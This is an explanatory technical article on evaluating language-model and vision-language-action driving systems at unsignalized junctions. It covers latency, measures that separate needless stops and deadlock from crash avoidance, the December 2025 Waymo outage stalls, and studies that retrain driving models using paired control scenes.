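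*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added artificial delay to driving networks that contain no language model, and its results appear to set a stricter limit on delay. Collision rates were at most 25 percent with delays up to 100 milliseconds and at least 83 percent at 200 milliseconds. At 10 metres per second, a car travels one metre farther in the extra 100 milliseconds, which is too little for stopping distance to explain the increase. Late steering corrections are a more likely cause. A model that only chooses whether to go or stop, while a conventional controller steers, might tolerate a longer delay.

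More frequent queries are not always safer. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tested a path-planning model, not a language model, at a busy intersection in Frankfurt. The model collided in 1.43 percent of runs when it made one plan for the whole six seconds, and in 14.04 percent when it replanned every half second. It had learned from recordings, and each new plan started from a position partly caused by its own earlier errors. A version trained in closed loop collided in 5.81 percent. The Delft team chose one query a second partly to limit cost. A tester should try at least one faster and one slower rate before treating a crash rate as a property of the model.

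### Newer models in city traffic

Closed-loop tests with several language-model drivers are still rare. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), a study of simulated traffic on a ring road, searched the literature from January 2024 to July 2026 and found 11 candidate works. Only one used language models as the main controllers of several vehicles in a real-time physical simulation.

The most extensive test since then, *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 112 driving tasks in a simulated city with passengers. The tasks include junctions with and without traffic lights, merges and unprotected left turns. In 80 tasks, the model being tested drives the only car controlled by a language model. In the other 32, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, drives three other cars. The table shows six of the nine models.

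| Model | Collisions, all tasks | Mean speed | Arrived, one model car | Arrived, four model cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 11.4 km/h | 20.0% | 9.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 | 16.8 km/h | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | 19.2 km/h | 65.0% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 | 19.0 km/h | 62.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 16.9 km/h | 36.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27 | 14.3 km/h | 17.5% | 18.8% |

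Yang and colleagues count collisions of all kinds on all roads together, so their results provide no crash rate for unsignalized intersections. It is also unclear how many runs each count covers, because each model attempted every task three times but has only one collision count. A count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.2 percent if it covers 112 runs and up to 1.1 percent if it covers 336.

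GPT-5.6 Sol would rank best on collisions, but it failed to reach its destination in most tasks. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also avoided collisions and arrived far more often. Qwen3-VL-8B was the second slowest of the nine models but had the most collisions, so driving slowly did not ensure safety.

However, a car could miss the deadline without stopping needlessly. The deadline was normally only ten seconds after a conventional simulated driver finished or the last scheduled event occurred, whichever was later. Simulated passengers also asked some cars to slow down. Without these passengers, GLM-5.3-Flash, another of the nine models, arrived in 63.4 percent of tasks instead of 50.0 percent.

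This simulation appears to pause the traffic while a model thinks. The model's commands take effect before the next 0.1-second step, however long it took to write its reply. GPT-5.6 Sol needed a median of 5.4 seconds to send a command in *DrivingBench*, so its clean record in *VehicleArena* may not hold if the traffic keeps moving while it thinks.

Yang and colleagues measured how much each model delayed or endangered the cars around it, compared with a conventional driver in the same place. Among the seven models they plotted, Qwen3.8-27B disturbed surrounding traffic least when it was the only language model on the road. When it also drove three other cars, it disturbed traffic most and caused the largest increase in collisions. This would be expected if copies of a model tend to make the same choice at the same moment. But the copies had prompts with different personalities, the two sets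 of tasks differed, and the collision counts were small. Rerunning the 32 shared tasks with a different model in the three other cars would show whether the copies were the cause.

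## Recognising needless stops and deadlock

To tell a needless stop from a justified one, a tester needs to know where the car stopped, how long it stood there and whether another car gave it a reason to stop, and no single measure covers all three.

### The measures and their limits

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Early stops | Stops made before the last position from which the car could still yield, per encounter | Needless stops closer to the junction, and crawling without stopping |
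| Deadlock rate | Share of encounters in which all cars wait for one another and none clears the junction within a time limit | Long waits that end just before the limit |
| Clearance time | Time from the start of the encounter until every car has left | Crashes and unfinished runs, which have no clearance time |
| Timeout rate | Share of encounters that have not finished at the time limit | The reason the car did not finish |
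| Route progress | Distance covered along the assigned route, divided by its length | Delay, if the time limit is generous |
| Unnecessary braking | Braking with no conflict to justify it, per encounter | Reasons missing from the log, such as a pedestrian who nearly stepped out |
| Variance of jerk | Spread of the rate at which acceleration changes | A car that stands still, which scores perfectly |

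To count early stops, a tester first needs the car's stopping distance, including how far it travels while waiting for the next query and the reply. A car at 10 metres per second with one query a second, a reply time of 0.7 seconds and braking of 2.5 metres per second squared needs 37 metres to stop. Stopping 50 metres out is therefore early, but stopping 30 metres out is not, even if the junction is empty. The figure of 1.42 early stops per run in the GPT-4 test also did not count waiting beside the centre.

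The deadlock rate depends heavily on the time limit. Suppose two stopped cars each independently go with probability 0.1 in every one-second round. The probability that both are still waiting after n rounds is (0.9 × 0.9)ⁿ, which is 12 percent after 10 rounds and 0.2 percent after 30. The same cars would therefore have a much higher deadlock rate in a 10-second test than in a 30-second one. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting how many encounters remain unresolved after 10, 30 and 60 seconds.

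Clearance time needs a baseline, because two cars on crossing paths can't both cross without delay. The baseline can be a scripted pair in which one car slows just enough to let the other pass. If the last car leaves after 10 seconds in the scripted run and after 14 with the language model driving, the model wasted 4 seconds. Using a lone car's time as the baseline would exaggerate the waste, because it would count the time that any yielding car loses.

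Judging whether braking was necessary requires estimating what would have happened without it. One method uses the log to calculate the gap the braking car would have left to the other car if it had kept its earlier speed. If the gap exceeds a limit chosen before the test, say three seconds, the braking counts as unnecessary. This works only if the other car would have driven the same way regardless, and it may have sped up because the first one slowed down. Rerunning the scene without the other car gives a clearer result, but it shows only whether the model brakes when there is nothing to brake for. Developers can also use such paired control scenes in training.

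Jerk is the change in acceleration per second. A driver who keeps switching between braking and accelerating produces a lot of it, so high variance in jerk can be a sign of hesitation.

| | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) | Variance of jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady car | 0, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| Hesitant car | 0, −2, 1, −2, 1, 0 | −2, 3, −3, 3, −1 | 6.4 |

The hesitant car's variance is 16 times as high. But a single emergency stop that prevents a crash also produces high jerk, and a controller that smooths the model's commands can hide its switches between "go" and "stop". For a system with such a controller, counting those switches is a more direct measure of hesitation.

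### A low crash rate from cars that rarely cross

The following numbers are invented. Two policies each drive both cars in 1,000 encounters, with a limit of 60 seconds.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 2 | 10 |
| Both cars waited until the limit | 900 | 20 |
| Both cars crossed | 98 | 970 |
| Crash rate, all encounters | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Crash rate, encounters in which a car entered | 2.0% | 1.0% |
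| Mean clearance time, completed crossings | 11 s | 12 s |
| Mean time with each timeout counted as 60 s | 55 s | 13 s |

A's crash rate is a fifth of B's, but in nine encounters out of ten its cars waited at the junction until time ran out. Its average clearance time is also shorter, but that average covers only the 98 encounters in which both cars got across. When a car did enter, A crashed twice as often as B. This could easily be chance, since A had only two crashes in 100 such encounters (95 percent exact interval 0.2 to 7.0 percent). The results therefore don't show that A is worse at choosing a gap, but they give no reason to think it is better.

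Counting timeouts as failures corrects the ranking, because A then fails in 90.2 percent of encounters and B in 3 percent. A tester should still report crashes and timeouts separately, because adding them treats a collision and a minute's wait as equally bad. Cars without a rule for who goes first crash less if they wait longer, so a change that reduces one count will often increase the other.

### How driving slowly became a success

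In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) obtained real results with a similar flaw. They had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma3-12B, drive a car on a simulated highway in November 2025. The models received the car's speed and the time to collision in its own lane and the lanes on either side, and replied with one of five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The surrounding cars followed scripts.

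An episode counted as a success if the car did not collide. A separate speed score ran from 0, for a mean speed of 20 metres per second or less, to 1, for 30 or more. The table converts the speed scores back to speeds and compares the models with a network that Anvar and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, without a language model. Each row covers 100 episodes.

| Road | Driver | Success rate | Speed score | Mean speed |
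|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Trained network | 89% | 0.68 | 26.8 m/s |
| Highway | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.23 | 22.3 m/s |
| Highway | Gemma3-12B | 91% | 0.07 | 20.7 m/s |
| Highway, faster simulation | Trained network | 79% | 0.64 | 26.4 m/s |
| Highway, faster simulation | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 0.26 | 22.6 m/s |
| Highway, faster simulation | Gemma3-12B | 94% | 0.05 | 20.5 m/s |
| Merge | Trained network | 73% | 0.74 | 27.4 m/s |
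| Merge | Qwen3-14B | 31% | 0.56 | 25.6 m/s |
| Merge | Gemma3-12B | 75% | 0.14 | 21.4 m/s |

Gemma had the highest success rate and the slowest driving on all three roads. Its lowest speed score, 0.05, corresponds to 74 kilometres per hour, so the car was moving slowly rather than stopped. Gemma never changed lanes in 300 episodes.

Driving slowly raised the success rate because faster cars pulled away, soon leaving few cars nearby to hit. The success rate didn't account for distance covered, so a slow car wasn't penalised for making less progress. Speed alone doesn't explain every result, though, since at the merge the trained network drove faster than Qwen and crashed far less.

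Anvar and colleagues conclude that the models systematically ignored an instruction to keep their speed up, but the prompt was ambiguous. It set a target of about 30 metres per second if safe, but it also put safety first and allowed the models to slow down "when unsure". A model that was often unsure could therefore drive slowly and still comply.

The researchers examined three single moments that provide better evidence. In one, the car was travelling at 25 metres per second with six seconds to collision in its lane, twice the margin the prompt required for speeding up, but both models did nothing. In another, the car was one second from a collision in its lane, while the lane to the right had a margin of four seconds. The prompt recommended changing lane in such a case, but both models slowed down.

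The same models also graded a network's actions while it trained, but their caution was less consistent in this role. When Anvar and colleagues added Qwen's grades to the normal reward, the network's speed score on the highway fell from 0.68 to 0.32. When they averaged the grades and the reward instead, the speed score rose to 0.78 and the success rate dropped from 89 to 57 percent. Qwen's grades could therefore make a network slower or more reckless, depending on how the developers combined them with the reward. The study's general finding of conservative bias fits Gemma better than Qwen.

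### LMDrive at yield signs

On a highway, faster traffic can overtake a slow car, but at a junction the conflict remains until someone crosses. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested LMDrive, an early open-source system, at such crossings in January 2025. LMDrive feeds camera and lidar data to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, and produces a path for a conventional controller to follow. They chose starting positions from which a safe choice existed, so LMDrive could have avoided every failure.

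| Test parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Critical zone, where the paths conflict | 20 m of the tested car's route |
| Tested car's starting speed | 0 or 4 m/s |
| Its distance from the zone | Just enough to brake, which is 1.9 m at 4 m/s |
| Other moving car | Comes from the left with right of way, starting 0 to 40 m from the zone |
| Stationary car on the exit road | 0 to 520 m beyond the zone |
| Top speed of LMDrive | 6.5 m/s |
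| Runs per combination | 5 |

LMDrive drove both moving cars. From a standstill, the tested car could safely go first if the other car was at least 27 metres away and the exit road had room. Otherwise it had to wait.

Li and colleagues found that the tested car crossed safely in only four of roughly 300 combinations and never waited safely. When the other car started close to the zone or the exit road was full, both cars tended to drive into the zone and block each other. In many other runs, one or both cars turned right instead of going straight, and some then drove onto the pavement. There were also three collisions, all from a standstill with the other car 25 metres away, slightly too close for the tested car to go first.

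The system had three collisions in about 750 runs from a standstill, a crash rate of 0.4 percent. That is lower than the human rate of 2.83 percent in the Delft merging simulator, even though the system could hardly cross the junction. Unplanned right turns probably lowered the crash rate, because a car that leaves its route may also avoid the conflict. A tester should therefore count a crossing as complete only if the car leaves by the correct exit.

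The blockages also show why a deadlock rate should come with a record of where the cars stopped. Two cars that both wait outside the zone are too cautious. LMDrive's cars got stuck because both had entered the zone, so making them less cautious would make the problem worse. Li and colleagues treat any stop inside the zone as a safety violation, whether or not the cars touch.

LMDrive did look overcautious in another test, in which it had to change lane to get around a stationary car. It stayed put in every run, even when the next car in the other lane was hundreds of metres back. Li and colleagues then removed the other traffic and gave it a route that moved to the outer lane, but it still didn't change lane. This showed that LMDrive couldn't carry out the manoeuvre, which the runs with traffic could not distinguish from excessive caution.

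### Progress and penalties in one score

The four systems in this study also drove longer routes in the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that combines progress and safety:

score = R × P

The score is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes. P starts at 1, and each incident multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.8 for running a stop sign. The score penalizes stopping halfway, but less than it penalizes hitting two vehicles. A car that stops halfway without an incident scores 50, while one that finishes its route but hits two vehicles scores 36.

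P alone can be misleading, just as a crash rate can. On the 36 Longest6 routes, LMDrive had the best P of the four systems, 0.81, against 0.70 for InterFuser, which contains no language model. But LMDrive covered only 24 percent of the distance, while InterFuser covered 80 percent, so LMDrive had far fewer opportunities to collide. Incidents per kilometre are a fairer comparison.

A route can be incomplete for reasons other than a needless stop. LMDrive mostly failed by leaving its route or getting blocked, and most blockages in the benchmark followed an accident. InterFuser ran out of time on 12 of the 36 routes, mainly because it often stopped too early at red lights, in the middle of the road instead of at the junction, and then waited through several changes of the lights. For unsignalized intersections, the benchmark specifies only an expected duration of 180 seconds, so a car could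 wait two minutes and still be on time.

### What makes a model choose caution

Needless stops may start with a model's general preference for the cautious option. The open-loop study by Bao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was the most cautious of three models on the freeway. It also measured what influences this preference, using 1,500 written cases for each of four situations and varying details such as the weather, the distances and how rushed the passenger was. The table gives the models' combined choices in three of the situations.

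| Situation | Most assertive option | Middle option | Most cautious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a freeway | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Meeting a car that is merging | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| Following a cyclist | 11% | 14% | 75% |

In the fourth situation, with a pedestrian near a crosswalk, the models nearly always chose the middle option, which was to slow down and keep approaching while working out what the pedestrian would do.

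The study did not define a correct answer for each case, so these percentages don't measure how often the models were needlessly cautious. The factors that influenced the choice are more informative. When the models had to merge, rain raised the probability of the most cautious option by 31 percentage points on the study's standardised scale, and a slippery road raised it by 9. Arriving earlier than the other car lowered it by 2. When the models instead met a merging car, the difference in arrival times had no significant effect.

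This order is hard to justify physically. A slippery road directly increases stopping distance, and arrival times determine whether there is a conflict at all. Rain can reduce visibility, but the prompt already gave the models the speeds and distances. The word "rain" may therefore have prompted caution that the positions of the cars did not require. A passenger's urgent trip to the hospital had a strong effect in the opposite direction, although it doesn't change the size of the gap.

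None of the four situations involved two cars crossing paths at an intersection, but the method would be easy to apply there. A tester can fix the positions and speeds of the two cars, vary only the weather and the passenger's errand, and count how often the model's decision changes from "go" to "stop".

### When stopping is the hazard

A needless stop can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose two cars travel at 10 metres per second, 10 metres apart, and the first brakes at 5 metres per second squared for a conflict that does not exist, stopping after 10 metres. The second driver has 20 metres in which to stop, but travels 15 of them in the 1.5 seconds it takes to react. The second car then brakes just as hard as the first and hits it at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. If the first car had braked half as hard, it would have stopped 10 metres farther on, and the second car,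 braking as before, would have stopped with 5 metres to spare.

The driver behind was following too closely, but the needless stop turned this into a crash. A simulation with only two cars on crossing paths can't show this danger. It needs a third car behind one of them, with a human reaction time and a realistic following distance. Language models seem able to take a following car into account. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the models slowed down for a merging car more readily when no car was behind them.

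The other danger is a blocked junction. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that a crossing is safe. With so many signals out, the requests formed a backlog, and cars stood waiting for answers.

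The best count of the stops comes from Waymo's own data, which city officials cited at a hearing in March. There were nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026, ABC7 News). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the same count of stoppages, and one car may have stopped several times. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is one long stoppage for every four or five crossings, although some cars stalled in traffic lanes and not at a signal.

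The stops had serious consequences that a crash rate would not include. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately.

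Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. But the software and the operation are hard to separate here, because the software stopped the cars and the backlog of requests for help determined how long they stood there. One car can safely stop to ask for help, but it is dangerous for hundreds to do so at the same time.

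Waymo told the hearing that it can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking. It declined to say how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic, the figure closest to a clearance time.

A smaller standoff in October 2026 involved a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, shown facing one another in a video embedded in *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026). A user's post on a Chinese news site, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (凤凰网, 2026), places the scene in Austin, on a narrow street lined with parked cars and not at a junction. The person filming reportedly said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room, without ending the standoff. These are weak sources for the details. A few days later, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez,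 2026) reported another standoff in the city, which began when a Waymo turned into the wrong lane.

If the description of the October video is right, the cars kept moving while none got through. Measuring each car's net progress toward its exit would detect this kind of deadlock. Checking for stationary cars would miss it, and so would adding up the distance driven, since reversing and returning both count toward the total.

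There is no evidence that a language model decided to stop the cars in San Francisco or Austin. Waymo's driving system includes a vision-language model, but the company attributes the San Francisco delays to its confirmation requests. The accounts of the Austin standoff don't identify which part of any car's software was responsible.

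## Training a model to stop only where it should

A developer who wants fewer crashes can train a model on scenes in which it has to stop. But if every training scene requires a stop, the model can score well by stopping everywhere. Luo, Sheng and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tried to avoid this when they gave two small, publicly available VLAs further training in November (*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). AutoVLA takes images from three forward-facing cameras and outputs its path as tokens. ReCogDrive uses one front camera, and a separate planner turns the language model's output into a path. The team updated the language model in AutoVLA, but only the planner in ReCogDrive.

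### A loop built on the model's own failures

The loop starts with recordings of real drives from nuScenes, a public dataset. Luo and colleagues turn these into 3D scenes, which a program can render from wherever the car is, and insert events that the recordings lack. For the first skill, they park a vehicle by the kerb and have a pedestrian walk out from behind it. Each scene has a paired control with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. A scripted expert driver supplies the correct path for both.

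They then measure failures by type. For the pedestrian scenes, the type depends on t, the number of seconds the car would need to reach the pedestrian at the moment the pedestrian comes into view. The car is moving at 4 metres per second by then. The expert takes half a second to react, which uses up 2 metres, and aims to stop 1 metre short, so 4t − 3 metres remain for braking. Putting this speed and distance into v²/2d gives

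required deceleration = 4² / [2(4t − 3)] = 8/(4t − 3)

With two seconds' warning, the car can brake gently, at 1.6 metres per second squared, but with 1.1 seconds it needs a hard stop at 5.7. Luo and colleagues divide this range into four groups and record how often the model fails in each.

The next batch of training scenes contains more scenes from the groups where the model failed more often. Each group's share is its failure rate divided by the sum of all four failure rates, and a rate below 5 percent counts as 5 percent so that no group disappears. If a model failed in 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the scenes in the four groups, a batch of 400 would contain 160, 120, 80 and 40 scenes from those groups.

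The team retrains the model on a mix of the new scenes and ordinary driving. The ordinary driving keeps the model from forgetting what it could already do, and makes up four-fifths of the samples in the pedestrian task. About 30 percent of the generated samples are controls. The team then tests the model on a fixed set of development scenes, keeps the new version only if it improves without too much needless braking, and starts another round. The final scores come from sealed scenes, built from recordings that the team didn't use for training or for choosing between versions.

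After five rounds, AutoVLA's plans avoided the pedestrian in 57.9 percent of requests, up from 26.1 percent, and ReCogDrive's in 76.5 percent, up from 39.0. Choosing scenes by failure rate seems to have helped. With equal amounts of training, ReCogDrive reached 75.1 percent when the team updated each group's share every round, 72.3 percent when it fixed the shares after the first round, and 69.1 percent when all groups had equal shares. The gap between the first two results could be chance, since the 95 percent interval around 75.1 runs from 71.5 to 78.7.

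Both models improved mainly by slowing down before they reached the parked vehicle, as the expert does in every scene. They still reacted poorly to the pedestrian. When the pedestrian appeared, AutoVLA's plan was more than a metre shorter than in the control scene in only 11.5 percent of pairs, and ReCogDrive's in 18.5 percent.

### What happened without the control scenes

Luo and colleagues also trained ReCogDrive without the control scenes and changed nothing else. The table compares the two versions after the same amount of training.

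| ReCogDrive on the sealed scenes | With controls | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that avoid the pedestrian | 75.1% | 94.4% |
| Plan clearly shorter when the pedestrian appears | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| Needless braking when there is no pedestrian | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Progress when there is no pedestrian, relative to the expert | 66.9% | 22.4% |

The version without controls avoided more pedestrians (first row) because it braked whether or not there was one. On an empty street, it planned to cover less than a quarter of the expert's distance, so the first row alone is not enough to choose between the versions.

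The needless-braking rate of 5 percent barely reflects this, and it would have met the team's limit of 10 percent for accepting a model. The rate covers only the first half second of each plan and counts a plan only if it is more than 1 metre per second slower than the expert's, so a plan that starts at normal speed and stops two seconds later is not counted. Testers should therefore measure how far the car gets in control scenes as well as how sharply it brakes at first. The expert also slows to 4 metres per second beside the parked vehicle even when nobody is there, so that much caution is not counted as needless.

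LAW, a third system in the study, contains no language model. Before the extra training, it already braked needlessly in every control scene, though its plans avoided the pedestrian 96.7 percent of the time. After five rounds of training with control scenes, it braked needlessly in only 0.6 percent of requests and covered 87 percent of the expert's distance, but it avoided the pedestrian only 79.1 percent of the time.

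An independent test suggests that the two VLAs also react weakly outside the Wisconsin scenes. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into 3,228 real scenes, between half a second and two seconds ahead, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. They compared each model's plan with the one it made for the original scene. Seeing a pedestrian raised AutoVLA's and ReCogDrive's share of safe plans by less than one percentage point, and seeing a car raised it by at most 3.3 points. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models did better, but often mentioned the pedestrian in their written reasoning without acting on it, so testers can't take a sensible explanation as evidence of a sensible path. Theodoridis and colleagues also found that briefly training ReCogDrive on edited scenes taught it to brake hard, including for unfamiliar objects,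 with little effect on its ordinary driving.

### A stop sign on this road or on the other

For the second skill, Luo and colleagues built scenes at two-way stops. In some, the sign faces the model's car, which has to stop before the line, let any cross traffic pass and then move off. The cross traffic drives at 6, 9 or 12 metres per second, and the first car arrives between 0.5 and 3.5 seconds after the expert has stopped. In the other scenes, the sign and the line are on the crossing road. The model's car should keep going, even if a car on that road is waiting to let it pass, so a model that brakes whenever it sees a stop sign will fail these scenes.

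The table gives the results after four rounds of training.

| Sealed stop-sign scenes | AutoVLA before | AutoVLA after | ReCogDrive before | ReCogDrive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops before the line | 10.0% | 89.7% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Stays put until cross traffic has passed | 46.1% | 98.4% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Plans that hit cross traffic | 10.1% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Moves off once the way is clear | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
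| Brakes needlessly when the sign is on the other road | 6.4% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops more than 5 m too early | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AutoVLA learned both to stop and to wait, and its needless braking became less frequent. ReCogDrive learned to stop at the line but not to yield. In about four of ten planning requests made while the expert was waiting, it planned to advance more than a metre before the cross traffic had gone, although none of these plans ended in a collision. One possible reason is that ReCogDrive's single front camera shows a car on the crossing road later than AutoVLA's three cameras do. Another is that the team trained only ReCogDrive's planner, which can't recover information that the frozen language model doesn't pass on. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

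These percentages are uncertain because the sealed scenes that require a stop come from only two intersections, with ten independent approaches between them. If AutoVLA's score amounts to nine approaches out of ten, the exact confidence interval runs from 56 percent to almost 100. For ReCogDrive, seven out of ten gives 35 to 93 percent. ReCogDrive's score also fell from 65.9 to 45.7 percent between the second and third rounds, although the team's rule was to accept a new version only if it did better on the development scenes. The sealed set is too small to rank two good versions, but chance can't explain the improvement over the untrained models.

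Luo and colleagues also calculate the stopping score at an easy moment, from a single request made 1.5 seconds before the expert comes to rest. At the expert's braking rates of 1.8 to 3 metres per second squared, the car is then moving at 2.7 to 4.5 metres per second and is only 2 to 3.4 metres from where it should stop. The model also receives the car's current speed and acceleration, so AutoVLA's 89.7 percent measures how often it would finish a stop that the expert had begun, which is easier than starting to brake 20 metres out. A car this close to the line can no longer stop 5 metres too early, so only the requests made 3 and 5 seconds before the stop could have revealed an early stop.

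The definition of needless braking is also lenient here, so a car that slows to three-quarters of its speed at every junction is not counted. A plan counts if it covers less than 70 percent of the distance the car would travel at constant speed over three seconds, or if its speed stays below 60 percent of the current speed for a full second.

The two kinds of stop-sign scene come from different intersections, so they are not exact pairs like the pedestrian scenes. A model could tell them apart by something other than which road has the sign, such as road width. A stricter test would keep the intersection, the cars and their speeds the same and move only the sign and its stop line from one road to the other. The right choice should then switch from stopping to going.

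The cross traffic also follows a script and never gives way, so these scenes provide no evidence about how often two trained models would both go.

### Learning one skill after another

People adapting a driving model usually want to teach it more than one thing, so Luo and colleagues repeated the stop-sign training with the versions that had already learned the pedestrian task.

| After four rounds of stop-sign training | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive |
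|---|---|---|
| Stops before the line, starting from the original model | 89.7% | 66.7% |
| Stops before the line, starting from the pedestrian-trained model | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| Change in plans that avoid the pedestrian | 57.9% to 56.9% | 76.5% to 73.3% |

To preserve the models' older skill with pedestrians, the team kept pedestrian scenes in the training mix, where they made up half of the generated samples. The models lost only 1 and 3.2 percentage points on that skill. The new skill declined much more. Both models ended about 30 points lower at the stop line than when they started from scratch, and AutoVLA's plans hit cross traffic in 7 percent of requests instead of none. More training rounds might have closed the gap, since AutoVLA was still improving by about 10 points a round.

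Pedestrian training also changed how AutoVLA behaved at stop signs before it had trained on any. Its stopping rate rose from 10.0 to 21.5 percent, but its needless braking at junctions where the other road had the sign also rose, from 6.4 to 10.7 percent. Later stop-sign training reduced needless braking to 4.1 percent. A model trained to be careful around parked vehicles may become more hesitant elsewhere, and a developer will notice only if the tests include those other situations.

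### From fixed requests to a moving car

All the stop-sign results are open-loop, with the expert driving, and the pedestrian scenes give a reason not to rely on those percentages. When Luo and colleagues ran the pedestrian scenes in closed loop, with AutoVLA controlling the car, the open-loop training that had improved its plans more than doubled its collisions, from 35.6 to 74.9 percent of 163 scenes.

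Open-loop training uses only positions that the expert would reach. When the model drives for itself, small errors take it to positions it wasn't trained on. The remedy was to let the model drive and ask the expert for the right path from each position the model reached near the pedestrian. After two rounds of this, AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 12.3 percent of scenes and got past safely in 78.5 percent. ReCogDrive's collision rate fell from 43.6 to 9.8 percent, then to 4.9 percent.

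On a test track, ReCogDrive drove a full-size van past a parked vehicle while the researchers pulled a child-sized dummy across the van's path. The original version passed safely in one of five trials and the open-loop version in four of five, without needless stops in the control trials. Five trials each are too few to rule out chance, because two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a fifth of the time. The closed-loop version, which had done best in simulation, passed safely in two of five. Luo and colleagues suggest that its training may have neglected the later part of each plan, because the simulated car carried out only the first half second. A team that trains a car to stop at junctions should test it the way it will drive, including how much of each plan the controller carries out.

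### A reward for being predictable

The Wisconsin method needs an expert who knows the right answer, but when four cars reach a junction together, there may be no single right answer to copy. *Post-Training of Vision-Language Agents for Decentralized Autonomous Vehicle Coordination* (Cole, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Maryland, proposes rewarding a car for doing what its neighbours expect. The idea is that a driver who commits early and smoothly makes it easy for others to respond. The thesis uses Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model for driving.

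A small separate network, f, learns from recorded simulations to predict how the positions of two cars relative to each other will change. The reward then penalises the trained car whenever the prediction turns out wrong:

r(social) = −(1/n) Σ ‖o′ⱼ − f(oⱼ, a)‖

r(total) = r(task) + λ × r(social)

Here n is the number of neighbouring cars, oⱼ is neighbour j's position relative to the trained car, a is the trained car's planned path, and o′ⱼ is neighbour j's actual relative position afterwards. The task reward covers safety, comfort and progress, and λ sets the weight of predictability relative to that reward.

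Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model proposes four paths for the same scene, the simulator scores each, and GRPO makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. Only the ranking of the scores and the gaps between them matter. Suppose a steady path scores 0.50 for the task and −0.1 for predictability, while a path with a pause and then a sudden crossing scores 0.55 and −0.5. If λ, the weight on predictability, is 0.5, the totals are 0.45 and 0.30, so training favours the steady path. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.49 and 0.50, so training favours the hesitant one. Cole gives 0.5 as the default in one chapter and 0.1 as the setting for the main experiment in another, a difference that could decide what the model learns.

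In the training scenes, four cars reach a junction without signals at nearly or exactly the same time. Training starts with slightly staggered arrivals, where one of the four candidate paths is likely to be clearly better than the others, and progresses to exact ties. Only one car learns, and the simulator's autopilot drives the other three. Cole also treats the collision rate as a hard limit, rejecting any version that crashes more often than the original model, however few deadlocks it has. With only a crash penalty, a version could crash more and still score better, as in the GPT-4 test, where crashing lost fewer points than finishing the trip. The limit needs a large test, though. If the original and the new version both have a true crash rate of 4 percent and each is tested on 50 encounters, the new one will crash more often, and be rejected, about 40 percent of the time.

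Predictability alone probably wouldn't settle who goes first, either. A car that always waits is easy to predict, and Cole lists always yielding among the failures to expect if λ is too high. If all four cars were trained with this reward, they could all learn to wait, and then none would cross.

The prediction network's training data also has no examples of two cars slowing down near the same junction, which is when its predictions would matter. The data came from 21 simulated drives in which the other car was never closer than 44 metres and the trained car never drove slower than 12 metres per second. The thesis also describes a version of the reward that gives a flat −1 to any path that strays 3 metres or more, on average, from the recorded one. If the recorded driver kept going, a plan to wait could easily stray that far and be penalized for yielding.

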